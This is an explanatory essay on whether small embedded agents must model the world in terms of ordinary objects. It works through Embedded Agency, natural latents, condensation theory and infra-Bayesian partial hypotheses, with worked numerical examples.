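# Do embedded agents need world models made of ordinary objects?

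## The claim that agents need tables and chairs, and the doubt about it

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, made of the same stuff as that world and smaller than it. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot working in a real kitchen. Classical theories of rational choice mostly describe an agent that stands outside its environment, takes in observations and sends actions back. In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a series of posts on what goes wrong with those theories when the agent is part of its environment, and they later turned the series into a paper. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contains a few paragraphs on how such an agent would need to model its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant write that it must be able to use models "which involve things like tables and chairs". A reader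 of the original post doubted this claim.

### Alexei and Emmy

The paper introduces its subject with two cartoon characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head the whole of every game he might be playing, and he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, since the game does not contain him.

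Alexei has a formal counterpart in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each ℓ-bit program by 2^−ℓ so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that weighting. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than any of the worlds it reasons about.

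Emmy lives inside her world, with no screen or controller separating her from it, and her decisions are facts about it too. She is also smaller than the world, which makes it hard for her to model. A fully detailed description of it would have to include a fully detailed description of Emmy, which would already be as big as she is. Her head could not hold that, let alone a description of everything else.

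Stated that way, the argument overlooks some possibilities, a point made later in the paper. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe, which could be quite short to write down, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Self-description is also possible in principle. In one of the paper's toy problems, the agent and the universe are programs that refer to each other's source code, using a programming trick known as quining. But Emmy cannot have her world worked out, state by state, in a form from which she could simply read what happens next, because she lacks the computation at least as much as the storage. Knowing the equations that govern every atom in a room will not help her find the door if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe.

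This violates an assumption that most learning theory relies on, called realizability. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predicted the observations well. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among these hypotheses and has a probability above zero. Alexei can satisfy this assumption, but Emmy generally cannot, because she cannot hold even one complete and correct hypothesis in usable form.

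Part of the theory holds even if every hypothesis in the set is false. If the reasoner initially gives hypothesis h a probability of π(h), and h gives a sequence of observations e a probability of h(e), then the reasoner's own probability for e is at least π(h) × h(e), because h contributes that much to the total. Taking logarithms shows that the reasoner's total prediction loss exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). A hypothesis that started with a weight of one in 1,024 can therefore outdo the reasoner by at most ten bits, however many observations there are.

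But it covers only prediction, and only in comparison with the best hypothesis available. Without realizability, Demski and Garrabrant warn, the reasoner's probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated, and it may fail to identify what causes what or to estimate latent variables well. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. For an agent with a camera, a table would be a latent variable, if it appears in the model at all, because the camera records only pixels and the table helps explain them. So the agent could predict its camera feed tolerably well while being quite wrong about what is in front of the camera. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy built a theory of learning, infra-Bayesianism, for cases where one cannot assume that the environment is among the hypotheses, as she explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*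 (2022), an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP.

### What the passage says

Here, a world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. It could be a set of equations, a simulation, a table of numbers or some pattern in a neural network. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world, such as atoms and forces, or buyers, sellers and prices. A high-level model describes the world in coarser terms that leave out most physical detail. An object is a part of a model that the model treats as one thing, which persists through time and has its own properties. An ordinary object is one of the kind people recognise in daily life.

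Demski and Garrabrant argue in one sentence that an agent needs to be able to use high-level models because the world is bigger than the agent. Their only examples of what these models contain are tables and chairs. They relate this to the classical symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols inside a system come to be about things outside it. They say their own interest is somewhat different, because they want a formal analysis that would give people more reason to trust a system. They also connect it with transparency and the oversight of AI systems, and ask for world models "made out of understandable parts".

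The subject changes there from the agent, which is small, to the people who have to supervise it, who want its model to have parts they can understand. A model can be very small and still be impossible to understand.

The rest of the passage concerns the relation between levels. Standard probability theory has little to offer here, the authors think. It is as though the agent had several Bayes nets, networks of variables joined by probabilistic links, each describing the same world at a different level of accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the cheap ones most of the time, and it must decide when a question deserves a more accurate one. The levels also fail to line up. Something has to translate between them, and they may flatly contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since everyone knows that the coarse model is an approximation, or it may be a sign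 that one of the models is badly wrong and needs revision. The passage ends with values. Everything people value seems to exist in high-level models only, and the authors count this as an advantage, because a person's values can then survive a revolution in physics. (What would happen to them if the high level itself changed radically is something a footnote leaves open.)

For the sentence about tables and chairs, the paper cites a 2015 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, which the bibliography lists as "Ontology Identification". The reference leads to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which does not mention tables or chairs. The article is about how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and in particular how to tie the program's goal to diamonds in its model of the world. Yudkowsky remarks there that a realistic, bounded agent would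 have something like a "multi-level map". It would know that an aeroplane consists of atoms, but it would think about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering.

That is an attractive picture of how a sensible agent would arrange its knowledge. Yudkowsky does not argue that an agent that arranged its knowledge differently would fail, and he adds that nobody had yet proposed a formalism for doing probability theory with such maps, even given unlimited computing power. The citation therefore gives a reason to want high-level models and a clearer idea of what they might look like, but it does not show that a small agent needs them.

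### The reader's doubt

The passage had appeared in almost the same words in *Embedded World-Models*, the text version that MIRI published on its blog in November 2018. An illustrated version ran on the discussion forum LessWrong, where a reader posted a long list of notes and questions in the comments. The reader had got through about two thirds of the piece and found almost every claim too vague to be sure of having understood it. The reader also regretted that the forum version lacked the blog's explanatory links, which included one to what Yudkowsky wrote about wings.

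In the notes, the reader questions the premise as well as the conclusion. The post says that an embedded agent cannot hold an exact model of its environment. The reader thought this might not be necessarily true and couldn't tell what assumptions lay behind it. The concession about an agent that knows the physics but can't compute the consequences shows that the question was reasonable. The reader also writes, "I doubt that high level world models are necessary," and complains that the meanings of "high level" and "things" are very unclear. The reader suggests that an agent of limited powers might reason in other ways, for instance "by modeling only part of the world".

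The complaint about "high level" is fair. The phrase suggests that models can be ranked by level, with quarks at the bottom and furniture near the top, but many useful models can't be ranked this way. Another commenter under the same post pointed out that one model might group people into families, another into organisations and a third into ideologies. None of these is above the others, since families are not built out of ideologies or the other way round, and which one an agent should use depends on what it wants to know.

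*Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, a post from the following year, gives a definition that doesn't use the ladder. Given a territory and a class of questions about it, the right map is the one that throws away as much information as possible while still allowing accurate answers to those questions. A street map and a map of the water mains both qualify, for different questions, and a builder who wants to know where to dig may need both.

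On that definition, the reader's alternative seems less like an alternative. A model is partial if it predicts only some features of the world, or predicts only in some situations. The map of the water mains is partial because it omits traffic and trees, and it is also coarse because it shows a pipe as a line. But a model can have one of these properties without the other. An agent might have an exact model of one gearbox and no model of anything else, or a model of an entire city that is rough throughout. If the agent with the gearbox model can get by, it counts against Demski and Garrabrant's claim. Their argument from size shows that a small agent must leave something out, but not what, so the agent could leave out most of the world.

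"Things" is harder to interpret. It may just mean "whatever the model is about", which would make the sentence trivially true. But if it means objects in the sense defined above, the sentence is a substantial claim about how a capable agent must be organised internally.

### Three claims and four kinds of need

The sentence about tables and chairs can be read as any of three claims, each stronger than the one before. The model claim is that a capable agent needs some kind of world model. The object claim is that this model must also be divided into objects. The ordinary-object claim is that these objects must be roughly the ones people recognise.

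An agent could satisfy the model claim without satisfying the object claim. Imagine a lift controller that distinguishes four hundred situations, numbered 1 to 400, and has a table showing how likely each situation is to follow any given situation and command. It can predict what will happen if it sends the car up, and plan several steps ahead, so it has a world model in the full sense. But situation 212 has no parts in this model. Nothing in the table stands for the car, the doors or the woman waiting on the third floor, although an engineer could tell you that she is there in situation 212. The design is impractical for anything much bigger than a lift, because the number of situations multiplies with every new thing that can vary. Showing that agents must model objects, however, would take a further argument.

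The object claim can also hold where the ordinary-object claim fails. A cleaning robot might treat a table and the six chairs pushed under it as a single obstacle. It might also treat the strip of floor along the skirting board, where dust collects, as a separate object, though no person would.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that any agent able to generalise to a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's behaviour. If the proof is sound and its conditions apply, it supports the claim that agents need world models. But a predictive model could have the form of the lift controller's table, so the result as stated does not show that the model must represent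 ordinary objects.

The word "need" is as unclear as "things". An agent may need objects in its model to predict enough with the memory and time it has, or it may need them to act. These needs differ because an agent can predict a great deal that makes no difference to its choices, and can sometimes choose well while predicting very little. The argument from size and the reader's suggestion about modelling only part of the world concern both kinds of need.

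An agent's goals also affect what it needs to represent. If its goal is to keep the chairs dry, it needs some way to pick out chairs, or something that reliably goes with them, even if it can predict the rain well without doing so. Most human goals are like this. According to *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, people do not generally have preferences over quantum fields, and the things they value are abstract and high-level.

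Finally, other people may need the agent's model to contain objects so that they can understand it. Yudkowsky's article illustrates this with AIXI-tl, a cut-down relative of AIXI that considers every program shorter than *l* bits that runs in less than time *t*, and trusts those that have best predicted its sensory input so far. Its best programs presumably represent the outside world somehow, and one of them might even model it down to the last atom. Yet there is no general rule for working out how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents, and an onlooker can be sure of the meaning only of its output, a stream of predicted bits from a webcam. This does not make the agent any worse at predicting or acting, but a person who wanted to know what it believed about diamonds, or to give it a goal concerning them, would not know where to start. AIXI-tl is not an embedded agent, because it is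 far larger than its environment, but the difficulty does not depend on its size, and a program that modelled only part of the world could be just as hard to interpret.

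## The case that a small agent must think in objects

A wooden table weighing 20 kg contains about 10^27 atoms. Each atom takes six numbers to describe, three for its position and three for its velocity, so a full classical description of the table at one moment would need nearly 10^28 numbers. But 12 numbers are usually enough to predict how the table will slide or tip when someone pushes it. Three give its position, three its orientation, and the other six the rates at which these are changing. The agent also needs the table's mass and shape, but those stay the same, so it can store them once.

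This simplification works because the table's atoms hold one another in place. If one corner moves, the rest moves with it, so predicting where the table will be requires almost none of the 10^28 numbers. An agent smaller than its world has to find simplifications like this, and treating a rigid object as a single thing is an enormous one.

The argument from compression favours coarse descriptions in general, and a description in terms of objects is only one kind. The air in a room of 40 cubic metres has about as many molecules as a table has atoms, yet a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, which are not objects, largely describe it.

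A second argument comes closer to showing that a small agent must think in objects. Suppose a room contains ten things, each of which can be in any of 20 states. The room has 20^10 joint states, or about 10^13. An agent built like the lift controller, with a number for every situation, would have to distinguish all of them, while an agent that treats the ten things separately would have to track only 200 states. The gap is wider for prediction. A table showing how likely each joint state is to follow each other one would have about 10^26 entries, while ten separate 20 × 20 tables would have 4,000 in total.

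Factoring the world like this also makes learning possible. Without factoring, an agent that saw a new joint state every second would need more than 300,000 years to see them all, and it would know nothing about any combination it hadn't yet seen. If an agent with separate tables has seen a kettle boil and, on another day, a chair fall over, it has a fair idea of what to expect when both happen at once.

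The argument depends on the things being nearly independent. The 4,000 entries are enough only if each thing's next state depends on nothing but its own present state. If it also depends on two of the other things, each table needs 20^3 × 20 = 160,000 entries, and all ten need 1.6 million, which is still manageable. If it depends on all the others, the total rises to about 2 × 10^15.

In a kitchen, the near-independent parts are mostly things that people have words for, because matter that sticks together moves together, and separate lumps affect each other mainly by touching. But this isn't true of every system. If two identical pendulums hang side by side, joined by a weak spring, they pass their swing back and forth, so neither is independent of the other. At least for small swings, though, the sum of their angles and the difference between them each oscillate at a steady rate of their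 own, and neither affects the other. An agent looking for independent parts would do best to track the sum and the difference, which are not objects. The factoring argument therefore favours objects only where they are the near-independent parts.

### Quantities that any model must contain

Both arguments start with parts that somebody has already picked out. *Natural Latents* (2025), a mathematical paper by John Wentworth and David Lorell on how concepts translate between minds, makes some progress on finding those parts. Wentworth and Lorell study when an agent can be certain that a latent variable in its own model can also be worked out from another agent's model. In general the agent can't be certain, because two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, a point they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

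The paper describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same environment. Their observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as events in two different places or at two different times. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but each explains the observations with their own latent variables. The paper defines two properties that such a variable can have.

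The first is mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is given:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help predict the later ones because they help reveal the bias. The early rolls wouldn't help someone who already knew the bias, so the bias is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to be mediators because they think a good model should explain all the dependence between its observations.

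The second is redundancy. A latent variable is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either one alone is enough to determine it. In the paper's example, a viewer can work out the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from any one of many small patches of the picture.

A natural latent is a latent variable that is both a mediator and redundant. Either property alone is a weak constraint, since a mediator may carry any amount of surplus information and even a constant is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent, at least approximately. It is redundant because measuring any chunk of the gas large enough to contain a great many molecules gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and all such chunks give nearly the same estimate. It also mediates between chunks that are some distance apart, because chaos in the motion of the molecules destroys other connections between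 them. Someone who knows the temperature therefore learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in another.

Wentworth and Lorell then prove that a mediator always determines whatever is redundant. In the exact case, suppose the mediator's value λ still leaves two possible values, a and b, for the redundant variable. X₁ alone reveals which of them is correct, and so does X₂. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so there must be some chance that X₁ indicates a while X₂ indicates b. This is impossible, since both reveal the same variable. So λ must leave only one possible value.

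The theorem also holds approximately, which the paper illustrates with a coin. Carol's coin has a bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches do not always have the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing one batch reduces the average uncertainty about the other's median from one bit to 0.058 bits.

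They check this figure with a rough estimate. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the winner of the other batch is seriously in doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. Under the theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A person who knew the coin's bias would therefore be almost certain of the median.

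It follows that Alice has the guarantee she wanted if and only if her latent is natural. She wants her latent to be calculable from Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose she has the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so Alice's latent must be calculable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be calculable from X₂ alone. It is therefore redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

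The guarantee also implies little about what is in Bob's head. When he uses X₁ as his latent, he keeps a complete recording of half the data. Alice's temperature is in that recording only in the sense that an average is in a column of figures, and Bob may never have calculated it.

A small agent, though, has little room for extra information. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains all of its information and perhaps more. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system will tend to represent natural latents if it has to predict some observations from others and has limited bandwidth somewhere along the way. They also suggest that a system that must not rely too heavily on any single input will tend to track natural latents, because a natural latent is the largest redundant variable. They offer both as intuitive expectations, not theorems. Still,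 this is a much better argument than the one from size alone, because it identifies what a small agent should keep.

### Pieces of a chair

As an illustration with furniture rather than gases, and not a result from the paper, we can take a rigid wooden chair and mentally divide it into its legs, seat and back. We assume that the observations are the detailed physical state of each piece and that the agent already knows the chair's shape.

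From the position, orientation and motion of one leg, the agent can calculate those of the whole chair, and any other piece would give it the same answer. So the 12 numbers that describe a rigid body are redundant across the pieces. They also come close to mediating between the pieces. Once the agent has them, the exact arrangement of the atoms in the left front leg is almost no help in predicting the arrangement of those in the chair's back. The little help that remains comes from other things the pieces have in common, such as being made of oak or having stood in the same damp room. These also show up in every piece, so the agent can add them to the latent. A scratch on the seat or a knot in one leg shows up only in that piece.

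Real objects have many properties like this. *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a post on how different minds could come to share concepts, gives the examples of a car's colour, which is visible on any small part of the body, and a tree's genome, which someone could sequence from almost any part of the tree.

The position of a piece of one chair can't be worked out from the position of a piece of the chair next to it. The 12 numbers stop being redundant at the edge of the chair, which suggests defining an object as the largest collection of pieces that share the same 12 numbers. By this definition, the table with six chairs pushed under it, which the cleaning robot treated as one obstacle, would not be a single object, because people move the chairs separately. But a chair bolted to the deck of a ferry would be part of the same object as the ferry. A curtain or a heap of laundry would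 not be an object, because its parts do not share a rigid motion.

Persistence fits the scheme rather better. Wentworth and Lorell consider a process in which, after some time, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has been thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged component is then approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. For the chair, this would include its shape and material but not the vibrations in the wood, because this morning's vibrations have no bearing on tomorrow's.

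An agent might arrive at kinds of object in a similar way. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, uses the example of dogs. Someone who wants to separate what is generally true of dogs from the details of any particular dog is looking for a natural latent between individual dogs. Whether chairs have such a latent is less clear, because one dog reveals a great deal about dogs in general, while someone who had only ever seen a beanbag chair would have a poor idea of other chairs.

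### What the theorems take for granted

The paper allows the latents to be only approximately natural, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, at least about the observations in question. This is a strong assumption for small agents, which have to approximate and have no reason to approximate in the same way. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) had already shown that the result can fail without it. A commenter on the post noted that the counterexample works even for agents whose models are very close by KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Another commenter doubted that two agents trained on slightly different data would differ in the way the counterexample requires. That may be right, but it is a guess about real learning systems, which the theorem does not cover.

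The agents also have to agree on how to split the observations into parts. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, and it may be the most important one for the object claim. In the illustration, the parts were pieces of a chair, so the chair had already been picked out before the mathematics was applied. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob divide the room down the middle. Either half reveals the temperature and the brightness of the lamp. But the right half reveals nothing about the position of a chair that stands well inside the left half, so no natural latent between the halves includes that position. An agent that used only this split could therefore find every natural latent without finding the chair.

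Even when there is little doubt about the answer, the choice of parts affects how strong the guarantee is. The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over 1,000 rolls, but the paper's bound on the error grows with the number of parts. The bound is very loose when every roll is a separate part, but grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 makes it much tighter.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one must be a quantity that an observer can calculate from either X₁ or X₂ alone, with the same result, and it must account for all the dependence between them. The heights of fathers and their adult sons are correlated, but no quantity that can be calculated exactly from either height alone explains the correlation. A good statistical model of these heights might well include a latent variable for shared genes, but that variable would not be natural, and another modeller could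 reasonably leave it out.

A natural latent need not be an object; temperature and the bias of a coin aren't objects. The two conditions pick out information that several parts of the world share, and this may well be a property of an object rather than the object itself. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, a mathematical post from 2024, begins with the question of what makes the redness of a marker pen the same as the redness of a car, but leaves the connection with its theorem for later. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* comes closer to objects, with a toy model of what nouns and verbs mean when people talk about rigid bodies. But that model assumes rigid bodies from the start, so it can't show that an agent that had never thought of them would have to.

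### Compression that keeps things apart

The opening argument also assumed that a compressed model of a room would contain something corresponding to the table, which compression does not guarantee. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski gives the example of a weather diary that records each day as sunny, cloudy or rainy. If half the days are sunny and the rest divide equally between cloud and rain, the shortest binary code uses 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, so each day has its own digits in the file. But if the three kinds of weather are equally common, each day carries about 1.58 bits of information, which is not a whole number of binary digits. The most compact code then has to spread the information from several days over the same digits, so no separate part of the file describes Tuesday. Similarly, the shortest possible model of a room might have no separate part that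 describes the table.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation tries to avoid this by changing what it penalizes. Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each guest asks one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. Once a guest has asked all their questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The penalty depends only on how much text is fetched, not on how much is stored.

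Under this rule, it is better to give shared material its own notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook had its own chapter on them, the clerk would have to fetch the same material twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. A single enormous volume would be no better, because the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer any question.

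Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) analyzes a very small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice. If an agent stores each word separately, every word takes two bits, because one of them records the topic. Answering a question about the first two words then requires four bits, although the two words contain only three bits of information between them. If the agent stores the topic once, tagged as relevant to all three words, the same question requires three bits, the least possible. If it tags the topic as relevant only to the second and third words, the question requires four bits again, since the first word must be stored in full.

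Eisenstat proved that arrangements close to optimal must all contain approximately the same concepts. Gillen and Chiang show in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that a natural latent is a special case of condensation, in which one variable holds everything the parts share and the rest is private to each part. Condensation in general allows many latents that cover different and overlapping sets of observations. In one of Gillen and Chiang's examples, 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A model with variables for the group centres, the cluster centres and the general shape of the clusters scores much better on most questions than one that predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Such a set of variables resembles a world of objects with parts more than a single temperature does.

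It works well there because one point is enough to show roughly where its cluster lies. Perfect condensation requires every observation to reveal, by itself, all the shared variables that contribute to it. Ordinary scenes fit this requirement less well. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's approximate position and orientation and smaller ones for the details of its branches. An agent should be able to work out the tree latent without looking at any particular branch, or information about the branch will get mixed up with it. But if the agent has seen nothing of the area where a branch is, it won't have a good idea of the tree's shape. This conflict hardly matters when the tree is much larger than the branch, but when their sizes are closer, there is no clean division between the two.

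Eisenstat's agreement results are strongest when condensation is almost perfect, and he thinks many natural cases, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, probably won't allow that. He hopes for weaker but still useful results. For example, two modellers of a random walk may cut the timeline into nested intervals at different places. Their latents then don't correspond one to one, but a few of one modeller's latents are enough to estimate each of the other's with reasonable confidence. The same might be true of two agents that divided a tree differently.

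In the review, though, Demski points out a gap that is more serious for an argument about small agents. Condensation counts the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. The clerks at the desk can do any calculation instantly, but a small agent like Emmy can't, so the notebooks that are lightest for her to carry may be very slow to use. Demski adds that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately.

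The theory also needs someone to supply its starting list of questions. Kirchner encountered this problem when scoring features extracted from small language models. With each position in the sentence treated as a separate part, one method of extracting features did consistently better than the alternatives on 50,000 openings of children's stories. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", a single concept that bears on every word of the opening. On random stretches of 12 tokens (words or fragments of words) from the web, no method improved on storing each token separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner takes this to mean that ordinary text has no shared concepts tied to fixed positions in a random stretch, though dividing it into phrases might have revealed some. The experiments did not test whether two good arrangements agree on their concepts, which is the part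 of the theory that bears most directly on objects.

### Where to make the cuts

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, is more confident about what compression can achieve. His *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a powerful world model that people can read and that is not part of any agent. He notes that people understand cells, economies and large computer programs despite having very little working memory. They do this by chunking, which means breaking a complicated thing into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. Ruthenis infers that the universe must be "well-abstracting", with a structure that can be learned in steps small enough for a human mind.

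In a model with this structure, each higher-level variable would hold all the information shared by the variables below it, so no bit would appear twice. Ruthenis holds that such a model is also the shortest description of the data that loses no information. A sufficiently powerful compression program, given enough data, should therefore produce one without anyone defining what a concept is. He would measure the description's length in a language people understand, such as Python, so that the model would also be readable.

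Demski disagrees, warning in his review that the shortest program for producing some data may be an incomprehensible mess rather than a beautiful theory of it. The weather diary shows how that can happen. Ruthenis's partial answer is that a black box like a neural network would take a lot of Python to write out, because every parameter adds to the length, so a tidy chain of definitions ought to be shorter. But he says this holds only if the universe has the convenient structure he attributes to it, and the evidence for that is mostly the success of human beings. Their success shows that a small agent can achieve a lot by chunking, but not that every small agent must chunk, or that another one would make its chunks the size of chairs.

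Ruthenis splits the work into three problems. One is to learn a high-level variable from a given set of low-level ones, such as a cell from its molecules. He thinks the theory for this is well developed, largely because of work on natural latents. Another is that the data corresponding to an object change over time. A light-sensitive cell in the eye may respond to the table and then to the door. In Conway's Game of Life, where the squares of a grid switch on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so it can't be defined as a fixed set of squares. To recognise the glider in each new position, an agent must already have some idea of what gliders are like.

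The remaining problem is how the agent could get that idea. To learn about gliders or tables from raw data, it needs to divide the data into many samples that each show the same kind of thing. But without knowing what kinds of things there are, it has no practical way to decide where to divide the data. Engineers can avoid this problem by building places for objects into the learning system, but whether such systems learn better has to be tested by experiment. Ruthenis wants a method that finds the divisions automatically. He called this problem "basically greenfield" and had only preliminary ideas about how to solve it.

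## The case that a model of part of the world is enough

An agent that models only part of the world has fewer divisions to make, although it still has to choose the part. The reader who suggested this in half a sentence under *Embedded World-Models* did not explain what the agent would do about everything else. Two lines of research offer answers. Kosoy and Alexander Appel study hypotheses that describe some features of the world and leave the others open. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, researchers have worked on models that predict the results of only some actions.

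### Hypotheses with gaps

Partial hypotheses are common in ordinary life. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example "all ravens are black", which leaves open everything about swans. But partial hypotheses do not fit easily into Bayesian reasoning, because Bayes' rule requires a single probability. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.49. If the agent supposes only that the coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time, that probability could be anything from 0.25 to about 0.56.

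The usual remedy is to spread probability over the possible biases and take an average. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Kosoy argued that this doesn't work for an agent smaller than its world. Her example is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is 0, with nothing assumed about the odd-numbered bits. Any average over the possible sequences of odd bits makes definite predictions about them, and the agent can use only predictions it can compute. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain from the start that the world is computationally simple. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" and says it is false.

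An example with invented numbers shows the harm this can do. Suppose the even bits are all 0, while the odd bits follow a rule too complex for the agent to work out. The agent is a Bayesian that starts with two hypotheses it considers equally likely. Hypothesis A correctly gives every even bit a probability of 1 of being 0. But its predictions about the odd bits are overconfident, giving the true value a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Hypothesis B is less confident about both, giving each even bit a probability of 0.7 of being 0 and each odd bit a probability of 0.5.

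A hypothesis loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gives the actual outcome probability p. A loses nothing on the even bits and an average of 1.74 bits on the odd ones, because it loses 3.32 bits each time it is badly wrong. B loses 0.51 bits on each even bit and 1 on each odd bit, or 1.51 per pair. B therefore loses about 0.22 bits less per pair. After 100 pairs the difference is about 22 bits, and the agent considers B about five million times as likely as A. The agent then gives a probability of about 0.7 that the next even bit will be 0, although all 100 even bits so far were 0.

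This does no harm if the agent only has to guess the bits, since 0 is still its best guess for an even bit. But it does harm when the agent's choice depends on how confident it is. Someone might offer it a bet that pays $1 if the next even bit is 0 and costs $4 if it is 1. The agent calculates that the bet loses 50 cents on average, so it declines every time, even though it would always win the dollar.

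Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, in this case all those in which every even bit is certain to be 0. The odd bits might be all ones in one member of the set, the binary digits of pi in another and uncomputable in a third. The set gives the odd bits no definite probabilities, so no sequence of odd bits can count against the hypothesis.

Kosoy (2017) proved in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster can learn regularities of this kind. Given a finite or infinite list of such sets, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true process. The forecaster can therefore learn several partial truths about the same world at once.

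Her proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. Each set has its own gamblers, who place only bets that are sure to be profitable on average if the true process is in that set. As long as the forecaster prices a zero in an even position at 70 cents, a gambler can buy a ticket that pays a dollar and gain 30 cents each time. The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which implies that no single gambler can win without limit. The price of a zero in an even position therefore has to rise towards a dollar. The gambler never bets on the odd bits, so can't lose money on them, whereas Hypothesis A was like a gambler who had to bet on every bit.

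The theorem covers only prediction. It proves that such a forecaster exists, but not that one would fit inside Emmy, because Kosoy doesn't analyze how much computation the forecaster needs.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to this work, questioned whether an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an agent is trying to learn which of two rules assigns a number to every network of dots and lines. Under the first rule, the number is the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to one another. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no joins. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the agent can find out which rule is true by asking about a network of ten dots that are all joined, because the answer will be 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied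 that such cases are contrived and that no learnable set of hypotheses is likely to include an exact description of the universe. Knowing the rule is also of limited use to the agent in the example, because it still can't predict the number for a large network.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, extended the theory from prediction to action in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A set of distributions gives each plan a range of expected rewards rather than a single value. Their agent picks the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. They call the imaginary opponent who always chooses the worst case Murphy. If the true environment is in the set, the agent will on average get at least its plan's lowest expected reward.

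Suppose the agent scores a point for every bit it guesses correctly. It guesses 0 for every even bit and is always right. Whatever fixed guesses it makes for the odd bits, the set contains a distribution in which they are all wrong, so it can guarantee only 50% overall. If it tosses a fair coin for each odd bit instead, it will get half of them right on average, which raises the guarantee to 75%. This works only if the odd bit is settled before the toss, because a Murphy who could see the coin land first would lower the guarantee to 50% again. Kosoy and Appel do not assume that an agent has a private source of randomness, because an embedded agent's random numbers also come from the world and may be biased or open to inspection.

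An ordinary Bayesian could have done just as well here with one more hypothesis, that the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin. That hypothesis would lose exactly one bit per pair and soon overtake both A and B. So the example shows that a Bayesian can do badly with a poorly chosen list of hypotheses, but it may not show a problem with Bayesian reasoning in general. The case for using sets depends on situations where treating something as a fair coin is different from knowing nothing about it.

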